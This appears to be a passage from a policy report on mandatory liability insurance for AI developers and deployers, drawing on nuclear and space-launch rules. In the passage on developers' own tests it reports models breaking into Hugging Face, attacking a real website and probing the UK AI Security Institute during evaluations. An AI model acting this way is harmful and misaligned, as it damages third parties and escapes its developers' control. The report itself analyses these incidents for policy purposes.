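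A checklist works for known safeguards, but nobody has one for stopping a highly capable model from deceiving its developer. Such failures are among the catastrophes the narrow mandate is supposed to cover.

Another objection is that insurers would lobby for weaker liability laws to reduce the claims they pay. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that courts often award more when the defendant is insured. A study of the changes to American liability law in the 1970s and 1980s found little evidence that insurers influenced them. The finding is only partly reassuring, because a monopoly insurer with five powerful customers would be a different kind of lobby. Trout wants strict liability partly because a monopoly insurer may prefer to keep industry standards low where liability depends on them.

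Private insurance might also discourage governments from developing their own expertise in AI. Trout calls this concern "very warranted" but thinks insurers can help regulators by collecting data on accidents and testing rules that later become law. Ramakrishnan (2026) is less willing to rely on liability after the event, arguing that it is inadequate on its own and in some respects makes matters worse. Ramakrishnan argues that government bodies or neutral experts must have the power to check how developers handle risks before harm occurs. An insurance mandate does act before harm occurs, but a private insurer has a financial interest in the result, so it is not the neutral expert Ramakrishnan has in mind.

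### Bills in the United States

The Trump administration supports liability but has not called for compulsory insurance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). On 9 October the administration's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, according to Eastland. The task force did not say what would happen to developers that failed to do so.

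Existing law may not give victims much to enforce. Stanciuc notes that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Several proposals in Congress try to fill such gaps:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes.
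- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.
- Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss a product liability claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

None of these appears to require a developer to buy insurance or post a bond. The AI LEAD Act comes closest to dealing with insolvency, but it leaves the victim with a claim against the deployer, which is little help if the deployer is the building firm with $500,000.

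Other federal proposals focus on safety rules. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would require large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act draft. An insurance requirement does not seem to be part of these plans, the senators' September talks on reasonable precautions, or the FRONTIER Act.

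State legislatures can also use a model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). Like Trout's scheme, it imposes strict liability only on frontier developers and only for catastrophes, but it does not cap compensation and leaves deployers' liability under other laws unchanged. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

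The bill also counts deaths, injuries and property damage that build up over any 12 months across all of a developer's models. If a developer's chatbots caused 99 separate deaths in a year, the bill would not apply to those deaths, but one more would bring all 100 under strict liability. An insurer selling only catastrophe cover could therefore end up paying for many everyday accidents.

The model bill does not require developers to insure, post a bond or prove that they can pay. It would make the developer in the blackout example liable for the full $30 billion, but the victims would still collect only $5 billion.

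## Who must be insured: developer, deployer or operator

Florida's robot law requires the company that runs the robots to carry insurance, while Trout's scheme for frontier AI would require it of the company that trained the model. If the law requires the wrong party to insure, a victim may collect nothing even though everyone has complied.

Legislators have at least four rules to choose from:

- Insure whoever controls the running system. That party decides when to use it and can switch it off. Drone law works this way.
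- Insure whoever can prevent harm most cheaply. Economists call this party the least-cost avoider, and making it pay gives it a reason to take the precautions.
- Insure whoever the victim can find. A patient knows which hospital did the scan but may never learn whose model read it.
- Insure whoever can pay. A large developer can afford a big policy and spread the cost over all its customers.

These rules often point to different firms. The last rule is also an odd basis for compulsory insurance, because victims need a policy least when the firm can already pay them.

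### Channelling: one firm answers for all

Nuclear law uses channelling, which means placing all liability to third parties on a single firm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explains the method in its commentary on the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear accidents. A public authority designates the operator of each plant, usually the firm that holds the licence, and courts must accept that choice. The operator is strictly liable. If a faulty valve causes an accident, victims cannot sue the valve's maker. The operator can't recover the money from the maker either, unless their contract expressly allows it. (It can also recover from an individual who caused the damage on purpose, but not from that person's employer.)

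Channelling reduces the number of policies. Suppose insurers will risk at most $500 million on an accident at one plant, and the operator and its 20 suppliers could all be liable for it. If the insurers divide that sum equally, each of the 21 firms gets a policy of about $24 million. If a court holds the operator and one supplier liable, victims collect at most $48 million from insurers. With channelling, the insurers can cover the operator for the full $500 million. The OECD adds that if operators could recover from suppliers, every supplier would have to insure the same risk, "a duplication of costly financial security with no additional benefit to victims".

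Channelling also shortens litigation, because victims don't have to prove which firm made the mistake. But it weakens suppliers' incentive to prevent faults. A valve maker that skips a test saves money and pays for none of the damage, unless its contract with the operator makes it liable. A nuclear operator can manage this problem because it is a large specialist firm that can inspect valves and negotiate contracts, whereas a hospital has no comparable way to inspect a frontier model.

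That may be why Trout adopts channelling but reverses it. Nuclear law makes the plant's operator liable and protects the reactor's designer, whereas Trout would make the model's developer liable and protect its users. This is a real reversal when customers run the model on their own machines, but less of one when the developer runs it on its own servers and customers reach it over the internet, because the developer is then partly an operator too.

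### Who can prevent the harm

A developer can often prevent harm cheaply because one correction protects every customer. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) argues that control moves from users to producers as systems become more autonomous. An operator who can reasonably expect a device to work fully autonomously must use and maintain it properly but has no duty to watch it. The European think tank interface turns this idea into a five-level scale for AI agents. The user bears most of the liability at the lowest two levels, and the developer and provider bear more of it at the top.

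A mandate that binds only deployers has a problem, at least where victims must prove fault. As a deployer's duties shrink, a court becomes less likely to hold it liable. The deployer's policy then pays for fewer accidents, even though the deployer still has the insurance certificate the law requires.

A sliding scale would also be awkward to insure. An office might have an agent ask permission for every payment on Monday and let it pay bills unsupervised on Tuesday. Liability, and so the need for cover, would then shift from one firm towards another overnight. Buiten and colleagues suggest labels, like those for energy efficiency, that state how much supervision a system needs, though they acknowledge that producers might respond by avoiding autonomy even where it is safer. Such labels would help insurers as well as courts.

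Deployers still make decisions that no developer can make for them. A hospital, for example, chooses which patients a model examines, and knows how old its scanners are and how rushed its doctors are. Buiten and colleagues give three reasons to keep operators liable: they can supervise systems that are not fully autonomous, they can keep fully autonomous ones updated and use them properly, and they profit from the use. In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu also stress incentives for the people involved, because they expect AI to remain less than fully autonomous for the foreseeable future. That assumption fits a diagnostic tool better than an agent that works unsupervised overnight. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that firms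 that host and deploy models may owe a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

Looking for the one party that can prevent accidents most cheaply doesn't work when safety requires care from both. In an example from Buiten and colleagues, a €1 million accident has a 5% chance of happening if either party is careless and a 3% chance if both are careful, so care by both saves €20,000 in expected losses. If we add hypothetical costs of €12,000 for the developer's precaution and €4,000 for the hospital's, both precautions are worth taking, since together they cost €16,000.

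If the law makes the developer pay for the whole loss, the hospital gains nothing from its precaution and skips it. The risk then stays at 5% whatever the developer does, so the developer skips its precaution too. The developer could prevent this by requiring the hospital's precaution in the contract, but only if it could check that the hospital complied. Splitting the loss equally doesn't work either, because care by both would save each party €10,000, which is more than the hospital's precaution costs but less than the developer's.

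A 70:30 split would work here, but a court would have to know both parties' costs to choose it. When the parties can vary how much care they take, Buiten and colleagues show that no division of the €1 million gives both of them the full incentive to be careful. They propose charging each careless party for the whole extra risk, which comes to €400,000 each if the accident happens. Courts would need to know the probabilities, which they rarely do. Still, the example suggests that requiring two policies for one accident is not always a waste, because it may be needed to give both firms a reason to be careful.

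### The model bills and contracts that shift the cost

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 bill on catastrophes applies only to developers. It covers firms that have used more than a set amount of computing in a training run (the suggested threshold is 10²⁶ operations) and that develop or control a frontier model. If several such firms contributed to a model, each is liable to the victims for the full loss and can then recover part of it from the others. The bill exempts deployers, cloud providers, users, universities and firms that build products on the model.

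Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second bill from the same institute, covers less extreme harm and does not exempt deployers. If a frontier model is defective, any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm can be liable for all of it. This fits the finding that safety may need care from everyone, while the first bill is closer to channelling. Neither bill requires anyone to insure or to prove an ability to pay.

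Both bills try to stop developers from passing the cost to their customers. A developer can do this by contract through a waiver, which makes the customer give up its own claims, or an indemnity, which makes the customer reimburse the developer for what the developer owes to others. An indemnity moves the loss, and with it the incentive to be careful, to a firm that may know little about the model, though victims can still sue the same parties. The institute argues that developers routinely shift losses this way to smaller businesses that have little ability to test or fix what they buy.

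The bill on catastrophes voids any clause that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify or defend a frontier developer against liability under the bill. An insurer is such a person, and a liability policy is a promise to indemnify and defend, so a literal reading would void the insurance that could pay the victims. A court might well avoid that reading, since the bill's findings identify only contracts with downstream businesses as a problem. A state that wanted to add an insurance mandate should still write in an exception for insurers. The second bill doesn't have this flaw, because it voids only indemnities from firms in the model's value chain, which runs from developers to deployers.

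A ban on indemnities can also block useful agreements. Buiten and colleagues note that if the law holds the wrong party liable, two firms that bargain well can agree to move liability to whichever can prevent the harm more cheaply. A large hospital chain might negotiate such an agreement, but a start-up that clicks "accept" on a developer's standard terms has not negotiated.

Nuclear law offers a compromise. According to the OECD, a country may let a transport company take over an operator's liability for nuclear material in transit, provided that the operator consents, the authorities approve and the company has the required financial security. An operator that takes over another's liability for a shipment must have a direct economic interest in the material. This stops operators from transferring liability to a firm in a country with low liability limits just to save on premiums. An AI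 law could similarly let a deployer take over a developer's liability only after showing a regulator an insurance policy at least as large as the developer's.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, would shield frontier developers from liability only if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If a state with that law required only developers to insure, most victims would have to sue deployers that were not required to carry insurance.

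### Four cases

The table shows who would have to insure under each rule.

| Case | Controls the running system | Can prevent harm most cheaply | Victim can find | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with a licensed diagnostic model | Hospital | Developer or hospital, depending on the error | Hospital | Probably the hospital |
| Small firm's agent on another company's model | Customer, small firm and developer, each in part | Usually the small firm | Customer | Developer |
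| Open weights that a stranger has modified | Stranger | Developer, before release | Perhaps the developer | Developer, if it is large |
| A developer's own testing | Developer, perhaps with a testing partner | Developer or partner | Nobody, until the developer comes forward | Developer |

#### A hospital and its diagnostic model

Suppose a model that reads lung scans misses a tumour, and the patient's losses come to $2 million. If the model misses small tumours everywhere, the developer can correct it for every hospital at once. If it missed this one because the hospital's scanner was unusually old, or because a tired doctor approved the result without looking at the scan, the hospital could have prevented the harm more cheaply than the developer.

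*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models how a manufacturer and a human user should share liability for harm involving an AI system. The manufacturer decides how many situations the system can handle alone, and the user must deal with the rest. Inattentive users intervene less effectively, which increases the expected harm.

If only the hospital must insure and the patient must prove fault, the patient may go uncompensated when the hospital used the model properly, because the hospital's insurer owes nothing and the developer may be a start-up with no policy. If both must insure for $2 million, they bear the cost of a second policy. The better solution is probably to make the hospital liable for the model's errors, require it to insure, and let its insurer recover from the developer when the developer was to blame, which is close to Bertolini's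 single-operator plan. The institute's bills would not help this patient, because both exclude models built and used only for a single well-defined task.

#### A small firm's agent

A three-person company builds an agent on a frontier developer's model and sells it to care homes to order medicines. The agent orders the wrong strength of a drug, and a resident suffers losses of $2 million, but the company has only $50,000.

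All three parties have some control over the agent, so control does not identify which of them should insure. The care home switched the agent on, the company wrote its instructions, and the developer can change the underlying model at any time. The European Parliament's proposal tried to sort out such arrangements by distinguishing frontend from backend operators, but it would have required more than one of these firms to insure.

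The company could have prevented this accident with a few lines of code that rejected unusual orders. It can also pay only 2.5% of the claim, which makes it the kind of judgment-proof firm that compulsory insurance is meant for. If the developer had to insure instead, it would have to cover thousands of businesses it knows little about, and the careful ones would help pay for losses caused by the company that left out the check. The developer might respond by inspecting its customers, but it might equally refuse to serve small ones.

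The second model bill could make all three firms liable for the full $2 million, but only if the model was defective. If the missing check was the only thing that went wrong, the resident must rely on other law and on whatever the company or the care home can pay.

#### Open weights in a stranger's hands

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a stranger removes the safeguards and uses the model to shut down a region's ambulance service. Requiring whoever controls the system to carry insurance would be useless, because the stranger would not buy it and a standard policy would exclude deliberate harm anyway. The developer is the only party a law could reach, and its last real chance to prevent the harm was when it decided whether to release the weights.

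The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophes makes a developer strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from released weights. Nuclear law similarly generally leaves liability for stolen or abandoned material with the operator whose plant it came from. Under the second bill, someone who substantially alters a model becomes its manufacturer, which would leave the ambulance service's patients with a claim against an anonymous criminal. But the developer must prove the alteration, and a change doesn't count if the developer should have known that releasing the weights would make it possible.

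One-year policies might not cover all five years of liability, because a developer could let its cover lapse and go bankrupt in the fourth year. A worried insurer also couldn't have the model withdrawn, because copies would already be widely distributed. A mandate would need to require the developer to buy all five years of cover before publishing the weights. Even then, the bill would not cover harm from a model trained by a university or by a developer below the computing threshold.

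#### A developer's own tests

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them, with no customer involved, so an insurance duty that began only when a developer sold or released a model would have come too late. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists internal deployment and open-source release among the activities that product liability may not reach. Negligence may fit better. *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, a commentary by lawyers published on Mondaq, points out that OpenAI chose to switch off safety classifiers and run models with offensive abilities in an environment that failed to contain them.

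An insurer would find that hard to price. It might normally require a developer to keep such safeguards running, but testers often switch them off to learn what a model can do.

The case also shows why the duty to insure can't depend on whom the victim can find. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events from the intrusion and still could not tell which model was responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A less forthcoming developer might never have said anything, and a victim can't claim on a policy without knowing who holds it.

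A rule based on control works better, as long as the law treats testing as use. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating anyone who deploys a model as if they had taken its actions themselves, and applies this to OpenAI's test. OpenAI would then be treated as having hacked Hugging Face itself, and OpenAI's insurer would pay. The institute's catastrophe bill also covers development and training, but a break-in that the victim contained seems to fall well short of the bill's thresholds.

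It is harder to decide who should be insured in Anthropic's incidents, because a second company was involved. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the same partner had built the evaluations in all four incidents. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

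Either firm could apparently have prevented this by checking the connection. Buiten and colleagues show that splitting the loss equally works badly when one careful party would be enough. Each firm gains only half the benefit of checking, and each can hope that the other will do it. The law should make one of them responsible, and the developer is the stronger candidate because it owns the model, profits from it and probably has more money. Some testers are not businesses. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* mentions a model that tried to break into the UK AI Security Institute's systems while the institute was testing it.

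If a partner runs the test, the nuclear practice of designating the operator would help. Before a dangerous test begins, a regulator could require the developer to register which firm is liable for it and which insurance policy would pay.

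## How much cover to require

After deciding which firm must insure, a legislature has to set the amount of cover. It can choose a fixed sum, tie the amount to the size of the business, base it on an estimate of the largest loss that is still reasonably likely, or require as much cover as insurers will sell at a reasonable price. These methods may give similar amounts for an AI system that does one job in one place, but for a frontier developer the amounts can range from a few million dollars to a trillion.

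### Fixed sums and sums that grow with the business

A fixed sum, such as the $100,000 in most of the robot statutes or the European Parliament's €2 million for injuries, is easy to write into law and to check. A legislature that sets one is assuming that accidents will be much alike. That is reasonable for the building firm whose AI agent schedules cranes, because courts have long experience of valuing injuries and deaths, and the legislature could require, say, $5 million of cover per accident. But that assumption is unreasonable for a frontier model, because the same fault might injure one person or black out a region.

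If the law requires a fixed sum of cover per victim, the total rises with the number of people hurt. At $1 million each, the insurer would owe $5 million for an accident that injures five people and $5 billion for one that injures 5,000. Insurers rarely sell policies without a total limit, so the law would also have to set a total, which was the original problem.

The European aircraft rule ties cover to mass, which is a rough guide to the damage an aircraft can do. The obvious equivalents for AI are worse guides. Revenue is easy to audit, but it reflects what a firm can pay more than what harm it can do. On Trout's figures, if the law had required cover worth 10% of yearly revenue in mid-2025, Mistral would have needed about $3 million, Cohere about $10 million and Alphabet tens of billions, so the firms least able to pay a large claim would have carried the least insurance.

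A developer can estimate its training compute before the model exists, so a regulator could use compute to set the required cover in advance. However, a more efficient training method can produce an equally dangerous model with less compute, which would reduce the required cover without reducing the danger. The number of users is a fair guide to everyday accidents, since twice as many care homes using a system will probably make about twice as many wrong drug orders. It is a poor guide to rare disasters. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that involved no customers. Weil proposes scaling cover with a system's dangerous capabilities, which is the right target, but capabilities are much harder to measure than revenue or users.

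### How American law sets the sum for a rocket launch

The United States estimates the likely damage separately for each kind of commercial space launch. Congress created the scheme in 1988, partly because two treaties make a country liable for damage that its launches cause to other countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs it in five steps:

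1. The company sends the FAA data about the planned flight. The FAA consults other agencies and must answer within 90 days.
2. The FAA estimates the "maximum probable loss". The rule on eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, defines this as the greatest loss that is "reasonably expected" to result. For harm to third parties, it counts any loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. For harm to government property and personnel, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.
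3. The FAA reduces the figure if it exceeds a ceiling. The statute, in govinfo's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, sets the ceilings at $500 million for third parties and $100 million for government property. The ceiling is lower still if the world market offers less than that "at reasonable cost".
4. The company buys the insurance, or proves in another way that it can pay, and normally sends evidence of a policy at least 30 days before the launch.
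5. If claims exceed the required sum, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion, in 1989 dollars.

To estimate the loss, the FAA simulates many possible accidents. It puts a price on each casualty and uses the number of casualties to estimate the property damage. FAA's *Financial Responsibility* states that the result, the "maximum probable loss", is not the maximum possible loss.

The required sums are moderate. The FAA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements as Determined by the Maximum Probable Loss (MPL) Process* (2016) lists $90 million of third-party cover for the flight of an Antares 230 rocket and $45 million for an Atlas V 401. The statutory ceiling is $500 million, which SpaceX's much larger Starship needed for the launch itself, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX's Starship No Longer Fully Reusable, Requires $548 Million Insurance Coverage*.

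If an Antares rocket with $90 million of cover fell on a town and caused $2 billion of damage, the insurers would pay $90 million, leaving $1.91 billion. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), a report from the audit office of Congress, estimates that inflation had raised the limit on what the government may pay from $1.5 billion to $3.1 billion by 2017, so the remainder is within that limit.

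The victims would still depend on Congress. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, allows payment only if Congress has already provided the money or passes a law to provide it. The president must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days of a court decision indicating that claims may exceed the insurance. The plan for a single event may not exceed $1.5 billion, with no adjustment for inflation. Unless Congress had set money aside in advance, it is unclear where the last $410 million would come from.

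GAO reported in 2012 that no third-party claim had ever exceeded a launch company's insurance, so this promise had not yet been tested. The promise is also temporary. SpaceNews reports that a defence bill moved its expiry from September 2025 to September 2028.

### The same method for an AI developer

Suppose a regulator accepts these invented estimates for one frontier developer. Each year, the developer has a 10% chance of causing a loss of at least $10 million, a 1% chance of at least $1 billion, a 0.1% chance of at least $20 billion, and a 0.01% chance of at least $1 trillion. The regulator then picks a threshold probability and requires cover for the largest loss that is at least that likely. To keep the sums simple, the last two columns of the table assume that every loss is exactly one of these four sizes.

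| Threshold (yearly chance) | Required cover | Claims the insurer expects to pay per year | Share of all expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10m | $1m | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | $1bn | $10.9m | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20bn | $29.9m | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1tn | $127.9m | 100% |

Moving the threshold from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 multiplies the required cover by 50, and nothing in the loss estimates shows which threshold is right. Choosing between them means deciding who should bear the rarest losses. GAO similarly describes the launch thresholds as dividing the risk between the companies and the government.

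The probability threshold is easier to choose for rocket launches because a rocket carries limited fuel and can hit only what lies near its path. Even with a threshold of 1 in 10 million, the required cover is often about $100 million. With AI, the possible losses may keep growing as their probability shrinks, so a threshold as strict as the launch rule's could require more money than the insurance industry has.

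The launch threshold is stricter than any in the table, even allowing for the number of flights. American companies made 154 commercial launches in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the FAA's estimates are right and no ceiling reduces the required sum, the chance that at least one of those launches would cause third-party losses above its insurance was at most about 1 in 65,000. With five AI developers at a yearly threshold of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one would cause losses above its insurance would be about 1 in 200 a year.

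Regulators would also struggle to tell a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. Suppose five developers operate for 20 years without a trillion-dollar disaster. The chance of this is 99% if each developer's yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and still about 90% if it is 1 in 1,000. Such a record would therefore be weak evidence for the lower risk, yet the choice between the two can change the required cover from $20 billion to $1 trillion.

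Potential losses have been hard to estimate even for rocket launches. In 2017 GAO reported that the FAA's contractors thought the agency had probably overestimated the number of casualties, set the cost per casualty too low, and erred in both directions on property damage. The FAA had changed its method for estimating the number of casualties in 2016.

In FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), launch industry advisers object that the FAA refused them full access to reports from its modelling contractor. They wanted companies to be able to calculate their own preliminary figures and see which design choices would reduce the required insurance. An AI developer would have the same interest, and an insurer could use a published method to check the regulator's work. But a developer that knows the formula can also work out how to lower its insurance requirement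 without becoming safer.

### What insurers will sell

The launch rule combines three methods by requiring cover equal to the smallest of three amounts: the maximum probable loss, a fixed ceiling of $500 million, and the most cover that the market sells at a reasonable cost. If an AI law copied all three, the probability threshold for the maximum probable loss would hardly matter. In the invented example, thresholds of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would all require cover of $500 million or less, which is under 5% of the expected losses.

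The market test keeps a mandate from becoming a ban, which was the Expert Group's worry about compulsory insurance in general. But it assumes that the amount of cover insurers will sell is a good guide to how much a firm should carry. Insurers often sell less when an activity looks more dangerous. If they offered developers $300 million of cover, then only $50 million after a serious accident, the legal requirement would fall by five-sixths just as the danger became obvious. A law could prevent this by setting a minimum and making developers prove in some other way that they can pay the difference between that minimum and the cover available.

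"Reasonable cost" is also vague, and the launch rule's definitions do not cover it. Trout heard from insurers that catastrophe cover for an AI developer might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At 6%, $20 billion of cover would cost $1.2 billion a year, about 40 times the insurer's expected claims in the invented example. A developer would call that unreasonable, but an insurer might reply that nobody knows the true probabilities and that it would have to keep a lot of money available.

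The largest frontier developers appear to have far less cover than this. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. That is less than SpaceX needed for one Starship launch. An Aon executive said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. By contrast, a large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for well-understood risks such as property damage.

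CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. That is five times OpenAI's reported insurance limit, so a developer can sometimes pay much more than insurers would cover. But a copyright settlement usually leaves time to arrange the money, and it does not frighten investors as a blackout or a mass poisoning might.

Trout's figure of $20 billion as the limit of commercial insurance comes from other industries. The largest single liability policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, seem to be in the low billions, and a few companies hold several such policies. Those insurers have decades of accident records, so the figure is better evidence of what an AI insurance market might eventually offer than of what a developer could buy now.

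Launch companies also say that the insurance market can supply only so much cover. The industry advisers call $300 million to $400 million of cover per launch "unreasonable and most likely unachievable" across the whole industry. They have an interest in lower requirements, and Starship's licence shows that at least one company could meet a higher requirement.

### What the limit has to specify

A law that requires "$1 billion of cover" leaves open how often the insurer must pay it. Many liability policies have one limit for each event and another, called the aggregate limit, for the whole year. Suppose a developer causes three separate accidents in one year, each costing $600 million:

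| Policy | First accident | Second | Third | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn per event, no yearly limit | $600m | $600m | $600m | $1.8bn |
| $1bn per event and $1bn per year | $600m | $400m | $0 | $1bn |
| $100m per event and $1bn per year | $100m | $100m | $100m | $300m |

A developer could describe any of these as a $1 billion policy. Trout expects developers' existing policies to have per-claim limits far below their yearly limits, and notes that many lawsuits over the same error usually count as one claim.

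The launch rule requires the limit to apply separately to each occurrence. This suits rockets because each launch has a clear beginning and end. For an orbital launch, the required cover generally lasts until 30 days after the rocket releases its payload. An AI model may run all year, and an insurer would probably refuse to cover $1 billion for every accident without a yearly maximum. The law could accept a yearly limit but require the developer to restore the full amount within, say, 30 days of a large claim or stop offering the system.

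The required cover should also be separate from the developer's other cover. If one policy pays for both copyright claims and injuries, a copyright settlement in March could use up the limit before an accident in June.

Legal fees can also use up the required cover if the insurer deducts them from the limit. The simplest solution is to require insurers to pay these fees in addition to the minimum cover. For the government's share, the launch statute instead counts reasonable litigation and settlement costs as part of the claims the government may pay.

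If a developer with a $50 million deductible goes bankrupt, the victims may never receive the first $50 million. The launch rule therefore requires insurers to pay from the first dollar, unless the company has set aside money for the deductible where victims can reach it.

The rule also keeps the policy in force if the company stops paying its premiums. If the company breaks the policy's conditions, however, the insurer may refuse to cover it but must still cover the others the policy protects, such as customers and contractors. The insurer can therefore still threaten to refuse a claim, which is one of its best tools against careless policyholders. But victims may go unpaid if the company that broke the conditions is the only one liable and has too little money. An AI law could protect them by making the insurer pay them first and then letting it recover the money from the developer.

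### Inflation and review

The FAA has valued each casualty at $3 million since 1988. If that figure had risen in line with the government's $1.5 billion, it would have been about $6.2 million by 2017. For a launch that might cause 30 casualties, that would have raised the required cover from $90 million to $186 million, before counting property damage. The $500 million ceiling does not rise automatically either. If it had risen at the same rate, it would have been about $1 billion by 2017.

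The ceilings remain at $500 million and $100 million, even though the statute requires the Secretary of Transportation to review them every year and propose changes that reflect expected liability and the state of the insurance market. A proposed adjustment takes effect 30 days after the Secretary reports it to Congress.

The thresholds have been just as hard to change. GAO told the FAA to re-examine them in 2018 and still listed the recommendation as open in 2026. By then, the industry advisers had proposed relaxing the third-party threshold from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million, which would reduce the required insurance and leave more of the risk with the government. They also wanted to keep the casualty value at $3 million, although officials had said in 2021 that it should rise to $5 million.

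Delays like these would be too long for an AI law, because a developer may release several new models in a year. Automatic indexing would account for inflation but not for new abilities. To account for new abilities, the law could require a fresh estimate whenever a developer begins a much larger training run, gives its agents access to a new kind of system or prepares to publish a model's weights. The launch rule is a useful precedent because it lets the FAA amend its estimate whenever new information warrants it, until the licensed activity ends.

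The law should also specify what happens if the regulator misses a deadline for reviewing the required sum. If the old sum stays in force, developers gain from delay. A temporary increase of, for example, 25% until the regulator completes its review would give them a reason to supply the information quickly.

### Whether liability should stop at the insured sum

Required cover is the minimum insurance a firm must carry, whereas a liability cap limits how much it can owe. A legislature can adopt either without the other, or set both at the same level so that no firm owes more than its policy pays.

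Developers already cap their liability to customers by contract. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A clinic that had paid $20,000 in that period could generally recover no more than that, however much an error had cost it. Third parties never agreed to these terms, so normally only a statute could limit what they can recover.

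A 2025 British law caps the liability of commercial spaceflight operators, according to Gallagher's *Regulatory developments in the space race* (2026). A cap is easier to defend if the state pays victims for losses above it. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found that China, France and Russia set no limit on what their governments would pay for launch accidents.

Trout argues for capping developers' liability for AI catastrophes, partly because insurance against such large and uncertain risks would otherwise be too expensive. Frontier AI may also benefit people other than the developers and their customers, which is another reason to keep premiums affordable. Trout argues that safety spending on rare disasters doesn't respond much to extra liability, and so doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful. Trout gives the $200 billion figure as an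 example and does not calculate it.

A policy's limit caps what the insurer can lose, so a developer with unlimited liability can still buy a $20 billion policy. The argument that unlimited liability makes premiums impossible is therefore weak. It holds only if the law requires the insurance to match the liability.

The argument about care depends on which precautions are available. Suppose a precaution would halve the developer's 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. With a $200 billion cap, the precaution saves the developer $10 million a year in expected liability. Without the cap, it saves $50 million a year if the developer could pay for the whole loss. If the precaution cost $30 million a year, it would be worth taking only without the cap. Trout is right if few such precautions cost between $10 million and $50 million a year, but there seems to be little evidence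 either way. Removing the cap would not change the incentive for a developer that could never pay more than $200 billion.

The main objection to a cap is that it gives the largest subsidy to the most dangerous firms. Suppose a second developer is ten times as likely to cause the $1 trillion loss. Under a $200 billion cap, the public bears $80 million a year of the first developer's expected losses and $800 million of the second's, even if insurers price the capped liability perfectly.

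A cap set at the insured sum also helps rich firms more than poor ones. Suppose an accident costs $100 billion and the developer has $20 billion of insurance. If the developer also has $10 billion of its own, the victims can collect $30 billion without a cap and $20 billion with one. If it has $300 billion of its own, they can collect the full $100 billion without a cap but only $20 billion with one. The cap saves the developer $10 billion in the first case and $80 billion in the second, at the victims' expense.

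Trout's proposal mostly avoids this problem because it puts the cap well above what developers are expected to be able to pay. A $200 billion cap would not affect the victims in either of these cases. But a legislature might instead set the cap at whatever insurers were willing to sell. If the cap were $300 million, OpenAI's reported cover, the victims of a $100 billion accident would receive 0.3% of their losses, even if the developer could pay them in full.

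## Bonds, letters of credit, self-insurance and captives as proof

A legislature that has set the required sum must also decide how a firm can prove it could pay. American rules on oil spills, coal mines and driverless cars accept several alternatives to an insurance policy. The forms of proof differ mainly in who pays the victim and who ultimately bears the loss.

### What each form of proof promises

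- An insurance policy passes the loss above the deductible to the insurer.
- A surety bond is a promise by another company, the surety, to pay if the firm does not. The firm must then repay the surety.
- A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a set sum on demand, for example to a regulator. The bank then collects the money from the firm.
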